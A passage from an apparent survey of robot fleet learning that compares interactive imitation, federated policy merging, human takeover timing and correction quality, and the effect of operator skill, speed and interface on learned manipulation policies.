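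Measuring novelty reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since networks trained on overlapping data can agree on the same wrong action. Every robot in the fleet runs the same policy and estimators, so they all share the error. A confidently wrong robot gets a low score, so the next policy has no correction to learn from. A fall at least leads to a reset, but a subtler failure, such as a phone box with its lid not quite shut, may not lead to any intervention. Random allocation sometimes sends a human to a robot that hasn't requested one, which may help explain its good results on the hand task.

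Another safeguard is to compare the policy's predictions with physical measurements. In Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, the policy predicts contact forces along with its movements. Software adds up the differences between predicted and measured forces fifty times a second and pauses the robot if the total exceeds a threshold. A plug jammed against its socket would trigger a pause even if the policy's action looked normal, but a plug placed gently in the wrong socket might not. Huang and colleagues designed the trigger so that one expert could watch several robots, but they tested it on one arm at a time.

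### Supervisors with different methods

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all humans act alike. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, short for Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, drop this assumption. Their policy is a network that takes a situation s and a possible action a and returns a number E(s, a), called the energy. Low energy means that the action fits what supervisors do in that situation. The energies define probabilities:

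π(a | s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To act, the robot searches for an action with low energy. At an obstacle, going left and going right can both have low energy while going straight has high energy.

This kind of policy needs a different measure of uncertainty. Two networks may each pick a good action, one left and one right, and so seem to disagree. Datta and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. They train two energy networks on different samples of the data and compute the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

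D = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions drawn from π₁ + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions drawn from π₂

If both networks assign low energy to left and right, each difference is near zero and so is D. If the first network's likely actions have high energy in the second, D is large. The formula is practical because Z, which takes a great deal of computation, cancels out. The logarithm of π₁/π₂ contains E₂ − E₁ plus a constant that depends on the two Z values, and the same constant appears with the opposite sign in the second average.

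In the main test of differing supervisors, 10 programs supervised 100 simulated arms stacking cubes. The programs formed four groups, each gripping the cube at a different angle. The new method completed 26.7 tasks on average, against 7.0 for the ordinary fleet method with the EnsembleDAgger ranking. With random allocation, the new method completed none. But the policy did not change during these takeovers, because Datta and colleagues found it difficult to script experts for live training. The test therefore measured how well the method represented ten initial demonstrations and allocated help, and does not show that a fleet can learn from conflicting corrections.

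The physical test comes closer to that. Two people helped four robot arms push cubes around an obstacle, and when both routes were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. This time the policy retrained during the trial. It completed 36.3 tasks on average, compared with 20.3 for an energy-based policy trained only on demonstrations and 7.0 for the ordinary fleet method. It needed 37.0 hard resets, about as many as the 35.3 for the demonstration-only energy-based policy.

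Datta and colleagues' method took 82 times as long to choose an action as the ordinary method, and about a second to estimate uncertainty for 100 robots. They also assume that every supervisor is optimal or nearly so, and their method is not designed to remove bad habits.

### Pooling weights instead of records

In the systems described so far, every robot sends its recordings to a central store. Each robot could instead train a policy on its own recordings and send only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that this would cut traffic from terabytes a day to megabytes.

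Averaging the weights of the robots' networks can destroy what they have learned, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. For example, a steering policy with two units might output max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 and −1. A second robot may learn the same behaviour with the units swapped. Every averaged weight is then (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged policy outputs 0 for every input and never steers.

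The remedy, FLEET-MERGE, reorders each network's units before averaging:

1. A server averages the current networks to get a reference.
2. Each selected robot looks for a reordering of its own units that makes blends of its network and the reference imitate its local data well. At first the reordering may be partial, so that a unit can match several others to different degrees, because this allows small, gradual adjustments.
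3. The method rounds the result to a true reordering, and the server averages again.

Merging can happen once, after training, or repeatedly during training. Repeated merging by plain averaging is FedAvg, the standard algorithm of federated learning, in which machines train on local data and exchange only model updates. On 50 simulated manipulation tasks, repeated merging produced a single policy that performed about as well as one trained on pooled data. Wang and colleagues treat pooled training as the upper limit for such methods. Performance declined only gradually when the robots merged less often.

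Two studies from September 2026 test how far this holds when robots do different work. *FedDRMan* (Pal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tasks from three collections. During training, each robot keeps its local policy close to the server's, and the server groups robots whose weights have changed in similar directions. In *RoboFL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), each site trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a large model that otherwise stays fixed. The server keeps the adapters separate and trains a router to choose among them for each input. It then condenses them into new adapters for the sites. The table gives success rates in per cent.

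| Test | Plain averaging | Pooled records | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, same collection | 69.1 | 54.1 | 80.7 |
| Pal and colleagues, different collections | 9.3 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 simulated tasks | 78.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 simulated tasks | not reported | 52.8 | 41.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 6 tasks on a real arm | not reported | 46.9 | 59.2 |

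Plain averaging breaks down when robots do different tasks. Pal and colleagues avoid this by giving up a single shared policy. In those tests, their server kept a separate model for each collection of tasks, and when they forced all robots into one model in one of the tests, success fell to zero. Their pooled baseline, at 54.1 per cent, is also oddly weak, since pooled training should normally do at least as well as averaging. This result may reflect how the baseline was trained more than any benefit of keeping data apart.

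The adapter method gives mixed results too. It leads by 1.5 points on the 50 simulated tasks, but Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few points. Its lead is larger on the real arm, with 60 attempts per task, but pooled training clearly beat it on the smallest simulated set. Their server also trained on some recordings of its own, and they offer no formal guarantee of privacy, because weights can reveal information about their training data.

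All three projects merged policies trained mainly on demonstrations, and none tested takeovers. Sending weights also means that engineers at the centre cannot look at a bad takeover and delete it, so any filtering, such as dropping the first moments after a switch, would have to happen on each robot before training.

### What changes when the supervisor is a person

The programs that supervised the simulated fleets never tire or misjudge a situation, and they understand any robot's predicament at once. Hoque and colleagues list perfect awareness and instant switching between robots among their assumptions. Instant switching may already affect their finding that short takeovers are best. *ThriftyDAgger* defines the burden on a human as

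burden = number of takeovers × (switching delay + steps per takeover)

Suppose a fleet needs 1,000 steps of steering. With no delay, 200 takeovers of 5 steps require 1,000 steps of human time, the same as 50 takeovers of 20 steps. If a person needs 20 steps to understand the situation before each takeover, the short takeovers require 5,000 steps and the longer ones 2,000. A ranking rule that moves people quickly between robots could look efficient in simulation but waste much of their time in a real control room.

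*ThriftyDAgger* tested human supervision of a small simulated fleet. Ten volunteers each supervised three ring-threading robots. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between requests for help. With human-gated DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and had no game. Using *ThriftyDAgger*, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under human gating, although the volunteers intervened less often (7.9 times against 10.6). The volunteers also found more matching cards than with the other robot-gated methods. This supports the argument that people should not have to watch several robots at once, but each session lasted only 350 time steps, too short to show how people perform over a shift. Experiments comparing real and simulated operators have found that the simulated operators misrepresent when people step in and what they do next.

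## Studies of when people take over and how well they correct

A recording with a takeover contains four stretches: the time before the operator steps in, the switch of control, the correction, and the time after the policy gets control back. The flag on each frame shows only who was moving the machine. A training program has to infer from it whether the movement was worth copying, and it can go wrong differently in each stretch. With the jammed charger, at 30 frames a second, the errors look like this:

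1. Before the takeover, the charger is already twisting, but the operator needs time to notice and react. A delay of half a second leaves 15 frames of failing behaviour marked as the policy's normal conduct.
2. At the switch, the operator's hand is seldom in the same position as the gripper. The first movements bring the two into line and may jerk the arm. Two seconds of this add 60 frames of "correction" that have nothing to do with the charger.
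3. During the correction, the operator may free the charger clumsily, or may have stepped in although the policy would have coped. The flag marks both as expert action.
4. After control returns to the policy, the operator leaves the controls alone. A program may count this as approval, but the operator may have overlooked the next mistake.

The harm from late takeovers and poor corrections depends on the learning method. Human-gated DAgger trains the policy to imitate only the human frames, so the policy also learns the jerky alignment and poor corrections in them, but the 15 late frames do no direct harm. A method that also learns from the policy's own frames may treat late frames and overlooked mistakes as good behaviour.

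A frame can also pair a good action with a bad situation. An operator who backs the arm away from a jam is acting correctly, but the robot should not have been there. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) handles such cases in cars by counting states as bad from shortly before the driver takes over until shortly before the driver hands back control. The period starts before the takeover because people react late, and it continues into the takeover because a recovery passes through undesirable positions. Under a rule like this, a program can copy the driver's steering and still learn to avoid the situations that made it necessary.

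### What makes people step in

Simulated supervisors commonly take over when the robot's current action is much worse than the best available one. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether people behave this way. Eight participants familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three object-handling tasks. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

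To judge these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function. The only reward came at success. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a situation d steps from the goal has a value V of about 0.99^d, which is 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.37 at 100. They then compared two possible triggers. One was the value of the robot's action divided by the value of the best action at that moment. This ratio was almost the same whether or not people took over. The other was progress over the last k steps:

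progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

People took over after the value had levelled off or fallen. For every participant, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times. People seem to tolerate a bad movement as long as the robot is making progress.

The procedure may have contributed to this result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the researchers had told them to do this, the participants were partly following instructions.

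People's patience also depends on how good the robot usually is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could correct the robot by pushing the arm. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed in 25 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 75 per cent for the others. They told everyone that the robot was learning, although it was not.

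People corrected the better robot earlier than the weak one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the arm took the most direct path, people interrupted the competent robot with 14 per cent of its path left, and the weak robot with less than 5 per cent left. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard, and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

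People therefore take over late partly by choice, and a fixed allowance for reaction time will not remove this delay. If the same pattern holds in a fleet, the period of failure before a takeover should get shorter as the policy improves, so older records would need a longer allowance than newer ones. The experiment could not test this because no participant saw a robot improve.

### How good the corrections are

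Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action against the best action in the same situation:

score = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

A perfect action scores 1. Actions in demonstrations averaged 1.91, and actions in corrections averaged 3.16. If the best action would leave 10 steps to go, an action that scores 3.16 would leave about 32.

They also scored each takeover by dividing the robot's progress towards the goal, measured in steps, by the length of the takeover. A takeover of 60 steps that brings the robot 30 steps closer scores 0.5, and a score of 1 is roughly the reference policy's pace. The score was below 1 in 83.0 per cent of takeovers. In 30.1 per cent it was negative, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's own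 in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

These figures may make people look worse than they are. A few wasted steps raise the score a lot when the robot has nearly finished. The score also relies on a trained network, which may undervalue a sound approach that the reference policy never uses. The participants used a simplified control that could move the gripper but not rotate it. Still, corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant. That counts against the assumption behind *π*0.6*, whose developers marked every human correction as good.

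Corrections also differed from what the policy eventually learned to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the human action with the action the finished policy would choose in the situations where people had taken over. The policy's action had the higher value, although people and policy both completed about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. They infer that the two were solving the task in different ways. This inference is less secure than the comparison with demonstrations, because the human action's lower value could mean that it was a worse action or that it was part of a different plan, and similar success rates are not enough to tell which.

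### Testing simulated supervisors against people

Researchers will keep using simulated supervisors because trials with people are slow and expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one from their data. It checks progress over the last nine steps and becomes more likely to take over if progress is below a threshold. The threshold that best fitted the human data was −0.158, on a value scale from 0 to 1, so this supervisor responds more when the value falls than when it stays the same.

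The researchers tested it on human data they had not used for fitting. They also tested a supervisor that bases its takeovers on the current action and one that takes over at random, as often as people did. The figures are percentages.

| Simulated supervisor | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5 | 60.6 |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4 | 44.9 |
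| Random, at the human rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Even the best of the three was wrong in more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted, so it is a poor guide to what an operator will do at a given moment. But a developer choosing between learning methods only needs a supervisor that ranks them in the same order as real people would.

To test this, four people supervised the training of six learning methods on two simulated tasks, 48 runs in all. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, repeated the exercise with each simulated supervisor, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation:

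ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods, and with n = 6, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.94. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human ranking exactly, and the other two supervisors matched that ranking less closely. For example, the supervisor that judged the current action made human-gated DAgger look better than it was with real people. All three supplied corrections from the same kind of half-trained policy, so the differences came from when they took over.

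A perfect match is unlikely to be luck, since six methods can be ordered in 720 ways. But the result comes from four people and two tasks, and two of the six methods were versions of the researchers' own.

The simulated supervisor's skill also affects the results. Most methods learned quickly when the supervisor never failed, and human-gated DAgger was competitive. But the imitation methods fell well behind the researchers' method when the supervisor succeeded in only 42 to 58 per cent of attempts. The supervisors in the Fleet-DAgger simulations were fully trained programs, so those experiments probably overstate how well imitation learning works.

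### Learning from the absence of a takeover

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, learns from actions that the operator leaves alone. Its constraints compare a cost C, which is high for actions the policy should avoid, with a fixed threshold B.

- For the policy's actions well before a takeover, C(situation, action) ≤ B.
- For its last actions before the takeover, C(situation, action) > B. The engineers may extend this to the first moments of the correction.
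- For every action in the correction, C(situation, human action) is lower than the cost of any other action in that situation.

Each violated constraint adds a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. For instance, an action with cost C that the operator let pass adds max(0, C − B). Training looks for the cost function with the smallest total penalty, and the policy then chooses the action with the lowest cost. The start of a correction can fall under two constraints at once, so the policy learns both to avoid the situation and to copy how the operator got out of it.

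Engineers have to decide how many frames before a takeover count as bad. For a test on a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps. They based this on how far ahead the car planned, because it usually entered a bad state only after planning to do so for that long. This was well beyond the driver's reaction time.

On a sharp right turn, behaviour cloning was still hitting obstacles after 1,680 recorded human actions. Human-gated DAgger needed 223 to avoid collisions and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311, but human-gated DAgger weaved from side to side. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. Most of the human-gated data consisted of swerves away from walls, so the policy learned to swerve. Expert Intervention Learning steered more smoothly because it also learned from the smooth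 driving that the expert had left alone. These results come from one corner, and Spencer and colleagues had asked their expert to intervene as consistently as possible.

A fixed threshold treats every takeover as a verdict on the robot's action. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model the decision itself. In their account, a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. The difference has to be large enough to justify the effort of taking over:

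probability of takeover = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort. Suppose c is 1. If the operator thinks their own action would be better by 2, they take over with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If they think it would be better by only 0.5, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent. Doing nothing therefore suggests that the operator found the robot's action about good enough, though not necessarily the best.

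The method assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the method needs no separate measure of value. One network imitates the person and supplies these probabilities, and another estimates what the person expects of the robot. Training adjusts both networks to predict when takeovers happen, and also adjusts the imitating network to reproduce the corrections. Only the imitating network runs on the finished robot.

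On a physical arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, Korkmaz and Bıyık's policy reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods they compared it with hardly improved. Their simulations are weaker evidence, because the simulated human decided when to step in using the same formula that the method uses for learning. A study with ten people gives some independent support. The model predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary network did, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. That guess is right more than half the time, because people intervened at a rate of 30 to 40 per cent.

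Two of the findings on human timing don't fit this model. The model is based only on the current situation, as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge, whereas Teegavarapu's participants responded to what had happened over several steps. The model also treats c as a constant, but people in the shape-placing experiment waited longer with a weak robot, as if c were higher for it.

How much a program should trust the absence of a correction depends on how often people miss errors and how often errors occur. In the shape-placing experiment, participants missed 11.3 per cent of the weak robot's impending failures, compared with 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's. They needlessly interrupted 2.0 per cent of the weak robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's.

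Wang and colleagues conclude that a missing correction is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1 per cent of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1 per cent of the weak robot's. These figures do not fit the miss rates. The weak robot would have failed in 48 of 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3 per cent of those failures, about 5 of the 21 attempts they left alone were failures, or one in four. The competent robot would have failed in 16 of 64, and by the same calculation only about 1 per cent of its uncorrected attempts were failures.

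By this calculation, corrections become less reliable as a policy improves, while the absence of a correction becomes more reliable. Nearly a quarter of the competent robot's corrections were needless, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the weak robot's. Wang and colleagues consider needless corrections the less harmful error because they still show an acceptable way to do the task.

Tired operators presumably miss more errors, but there is little evidence on this. In the same experiment, people missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second, perhaps because they were still getting used to the robot. Fatigue would produce the opposite pattern, though the session was short enough for participants to stand throughout. None of these studies followed operators through a working shift or had one person watch several machines. The closest measurement is the three-robot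 trial in *ThriftyDAgger*, where volunteers who had to watch continuously completed fewer tasks.

### Starting the correction earlier

Engineers can also reduce label errors while collecting the data. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, let the operator rewind the robot. Their machine has two arms and two hands with 20 joints each, so an operator's fingers almost never match the robot's at the moment of takeover. A takeover runs as follows:

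1. The system keeps the last five seconds of the robot's positions in memory.
2. When the operator expects a failure, they pick a moment within those five seconds, and the robot returns to the position it had then.
3. A display shows the operator's pose next to the robot's, so that the operator can bring the two into line before taking control.
4. Over the next two seconds, the command to each hand shifts gradually from the policy's last command to the operator's live one.
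5. The operator finishes the attempt. The record contains the operator's own commands from the start, including those two seconds.

Rewinding deals with late reactions, and the display and gradual shift deal with the jerk when control switches. On the task of passing a marker from one hand to the other, a policy trained on 200 demonstrations succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts. Adding fifty corrections raised this to 65 per cent, and another fifty raised it to 70 per cent. On all four tasks where the team used corrections, the corrections worked better than an equal number of extra demonstrations.

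The comparison with demonstrations gives corrections an advantage, since 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of human work and 100 demonstrations took 2.0. Zhu and colleagues also did not test corrections without rewinding, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewinding.

Rewinding also has a physical limit, because it moves the robot back but not the objects. The team could not use corrections on a fifth task, turning a marker within one hand, because returning the fingers to an earlier position did not put the marker back. A charger that has fallen out of the gripper would cause the same problem.

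Another option is to show the operator an error before it happens. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator a headset that draws the policy's next 30 actions, about a second and a half of movement, as coloured traces in the real workspace. The operator takes over when the traces lead towards an error and hands back control when they look right. During the correction, the policy keeps generating movements that the robot does not carry out. The system stores each rejected movement with the one the robot made instead from the same position.

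Early corrections led to far fewer unnecessary recoveries, such as backing away when nothing was wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained policies by imitation on either early or ordinary corrections and counted these recoveries in 120 successful attempts of each kind. They found 21 with early corrections and 214 with ordinary ones. As with the weaving car, a policy that learns from many recoveries tends to make them when they aren't needed.

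The effect on success depended on the training method. Besides plain imitation, Jiang and colleagues tried preference training, which trains the policy to fit the executed movement better than the rejected proposal. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over four tasks with 25 attempts at each. Every policy learned from five attempts with corrections, and the mixed set had two early ones and three ordinary ones. Before any corrections, the average was 16 per cent.

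| Training method | Ordinary corrections | Early corrections | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 37 | 40 | 52 |
| Preference training | 31 | 54 | 12 |

Training by imitation on early corrections alone made little difference, and training on a mix of early and late corrections worked best, plausibly because a policy needs some examples of getting out of trouble, which early corrections leave out. Preference training on early corrections improved the policy a great deal, but on the mixed set it left the policy no better than before any correction. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. A fleet's data would normally be mixed, because some operators step in early and others wait.

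## Experiments on operator differences and on filtering the data

Studies of takeovers describe how operators behave but don't measure how much their differences affect the finished policy. To measure this, researchers train the same kind of policy on different people's recordings and compare success rates. Most of these experiments use whole demonstrations. Takeovers are harder to compare between people because what an operator corrects depends on the policy running at the time.

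### Six operators against one

Many of the comparisons use robomimic, a collection of recordings that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues presented in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations and a group of six operators recorded 300, 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

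The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that received exact object positions instead of camera images. Plain behaviour cloning chooses each action from the current situation alone, while the version with memory also uses the preceding steps.

| Task | Plain, one operator | Plain, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
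| Move a can to another bin | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

The larger, mixed set never gave a better policy. The difference was small or absent on the easy tasks, and it narrowed on the nut task when the policies had memory. It widened again when the policies worked from camera images. On the hammer task, for example, the version with memory fell from 72.0 to 42.0 per cent. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy at many points in its training and reported the best result.

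This comparison changes two things at once, the number of people and their skill. Smaller subsets of the nut recordings help to separate them.

| Source of the demonstrations | Number | Plain | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
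| Experienced and adequate pairs | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Operators' skill mattered a great deal, but the effect of adding less skilled recordings depended on the learning method. Adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's hurt plain cloning but helped the version with memory. Memory may help because people do not act on the current moment alone. The form of the output also matters. The version with memory predicts a weighted mix of possible actions, and when Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action instead, its success on the six-operator hammer data fell by 58 per cent.

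Deliberately bad recordings do more damage. The policy with memory succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts when trained on 200 good recordings, but in 70 per cent when the operator tossed the can outside the bin in half of the 200.

### How many demonstrations a weaker operator is worth

A company planning a collection would want to know how many demonstrations from one operator match a given number from another. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) calculated this from robomimic's recordings in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They trained policies with memory on sets of different sizes from the experienced and inexperienced pairs, then compared the set sizes that gave the same success rate. On the nut task, the inexperienced pair's set had to be 1.55 times as large, so about 62 of their demonstrations were as useful as 40 from the experienced pair.

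Most of that gap came from slowness. Robomimic counts an attempt as a failure after 25 seconds, and policies trained on slow demonstrations are slow too. With 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair, the policy succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts within 25 seconds and 52 per cent within 100 seconds. With 100 from the experienced pair, the rate rose only from 55 to 57 per cent, so the ratio between the two pairs' success rates fell to 1.11 at the longer limit. On the can task it fell much less, from 1.88 to 1.61, so the weaker recordings there had faults that extra time did not fix. Even with 100 seconds allowed, the slower nut policies achieved 26 per cent fewer successes per unit of running time, which would matter on a packing line.

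Guo and colleagues then tested whether these values add up in a mixture. If an inexperienced operator's demonstration is worth 1/1.55, or 0.65, of an experienced operator's, then demonstrations in an equal mix should average 0.82, and 122 of them should match 100 from the experienced pair. The mixture needed about 138, which is 13 per cent more than predicted. The excess was 13 to 14 per cent at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds.

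At the longer time limits, replacing half of the inexperienced pair's recordings with better ones made the policy worse. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the half-and-half policies succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts, compared with 52 per cent for policies trained only on the inexperienced pair. Longer recordings normally supply more training examples, which might have tilted the mixture towards this slower pair, but the extra loss in performance remained when the researchers sampled every demonstration equally often.

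This conflicts with the averaging formula for pooled error, which assumes that people scatter around one right action. Two people who work differently may be hard to imitate together even if each is easy to imitate alone. Even the two experienced operators' demonstrations seem to have interfered with each other. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one of these operators had odds of success about 1.8 times as high as policies trained on both. Robomimic's published figures show little sign of this effect, since 90 demonstrations gave a success rate of 67.3 per cent from the single expert and 66.0 per cent from the experienced pair. Guo and colleagues' test used more training runs, but it relied on the same few people, and another pair's demonstrations might have interfered more or less.

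For a fleet, it matters whether a weaker operator's recordings replace better ones or are added to them. In every case tested, adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to an equal number from the experienced pair raised success. Adding 40 to the experienced pair's 40 helped about as much as adding 18 more from the experienced pair. The inexperienced pair's demonstrations were less attractive as a way to save money, because each took nearly twice as long to record. Building the whole set from them would be cheaper only if the inexperienced pair earned less than a third of the experienced pair's hourly pay.

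### Speed, style and consistency

Guo and colleagues do not establish why mixtures have an added disadvantage, but they consider their result consistent with an explanation in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Current policies usually predict a sequence of actions covering a fixed length of time. Suppose two operators move a gripper along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. In one second, the fast operator covers 10 centimetres and the slow one 5. The training data therefore pair the same starting camera image with two different action sequences, even though the operators chose the same path.

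Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds as follows:

1. They train a small network to predict, from the camera images, how far operators typically move during one run of actions in that situation.
2. For each training example, they look for the stretch of the recording that covers about that distance. It can be between half and one and a half times the usual length.
3. They stretch or compress it to the standard number of actions and train the policy on the result.

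If the typical distance is 7.5 centimetres and a run has 30 actions, the slow operator's example would contain 45 recorded actions compressed into 30, and the fast operator's would contain about 22 stretched to 30. Because the prediction depends on the situation, the robot can still slow down to insert a plug.

On four household tasks with a physical robot, the method raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 means that the robot completed every step. Shi and colleagues obtained a similar gain by using two and a half times as much pretraining data. When they applied the method only to the final fine-tuning, 60 treated demonstrations did as well as 120 untreated ones. The method does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. It also does not remove pointless pauses, and it requires a robot that can follow the altered movements accurately.

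Speed is one part of a broader property that Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh called action consistency in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023): how far people do the same thing in the same situation. They set it beside state diversity, the range of situations that the recordings cover. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, estimate the opposite of consistency, action variance, from the K most similar situations in the data:

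action variance = average over all steps of (action − mean action in the K most similar situations)²

If the gripper moved 1, 2 and 3 centimetres to the right in three similar situations, the mean is 2. A step of 2 centimetres adds nothing to the variance, and a step of 5 adds 9, the square of its distance from the mean. In their version, situations count as similar if the robot is in a similar position, whatever the cameras show. An operator who moves differently because an object has shifted will therefore look inconsistent.

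### What the operator holds and sees

Some inconsistency comes from the equipment. Li and colleagues had one person demonstrate three tasks, 100 times each, with a virtual-reality controller, then did the same with a 3D mouse and with the person guiding the robot's arm by hand. Hand-guiding produced the most consistent actions and the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did badly at pressing a soap dispenser because it records where the arm went but not how hard the person pushed, so the robot could reach the recorded position without pressing hard enough.

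The two kinds of remote control covered a wider range of situations than hand guidance. Mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations with many from the virtual-reality controller worked best, beating either source alone by 20 per cent on average. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, mixing hurt performance. But the same person made all the recordings in the interface comparison, so only the interface varied.

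Software can also assist the operator. In Sha, Wang and colleagues' *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), a program makes small corrections to the operator's commands during delicate assembly. It was trained in simulation with a model of human behaviour built from less than five minutes of real operation. The researchers then trained one policy on 34 successful unassisted demonstrations and another on 34 successful assisted ones. The first grasped the part in 6 of 20 attempts and never inserted it, while the second grasped it in 19 and inserted it in 9. Success labels would not have distinguished the two sets of demonstrations, since all of them had succeeded. In a related approach, *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) lets the operator press a button to start a preprogrammed movement, and the policy learns when to trigger it, which also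 led to better policies.

Operators can also respond to things that the policy cannot observe. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), people drove mobile robots to push boxes, either watching the scene directly or seeing only the robot's camera view. Every policy did substantially better when trained on the camera-only driving, even though that driving may have been worse.

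In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) varied what 18 beginners saw as they used a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug into a box. Six saw the hand itself. Six saw only coloured markers at the fingertips and joints, which brightened near the mug. The last six also saw only markers, but just those on the thumb and index finger were coloured and brightened, and the rest were grey. This last group reported the least mental effort and succeeded most often, in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for the group that saw the hand itself.

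How well their demonstrations trained a policy, though, depended on what the policy observed. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy observed the scene as a cloud of points in space, along with the robot's joint positions, the thumb-and-finger group's data gave the worst result of the three, 46.3 per cent success within 400 steps. When it observed the positions of the markers and two points on the mug, the same data gave the best result, 57.3 per cent. Perhaps these operators judged their grasp by the distance between marker and mug, which was easier to compute from the second policy's observations. But the group with all markers coloured had the same cue, and its data gave no better results with the second type of policy. Demonstrations by four experts gave better policies in both cases, with 62 and 70 per cent success.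 Each group had only six people, so differences between individuals could account for part of the pattern.

Beginners also improve quickly. In Myers, Yamsani and colleagues' *TRIP-Bag* (2026), ten people who had never operated a robot remotely got steadily faster at handing toy fruit from one arm to the other within ten attempts. A label such as "inexperienced" may therefore be less accurate for a person's second hour than for their first.

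### Cues that merely accompany the right action

A policy can also learn the wrong cue from a skilled and consistent operator's data. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, a policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is ahead. The light comes on only after braking, so the car never starts to brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their experiments, they added the expert's previous action to the policy's observations, in some video games by printing it on the screen. The policies still predicted the recorded actions accurately, but they played worse.

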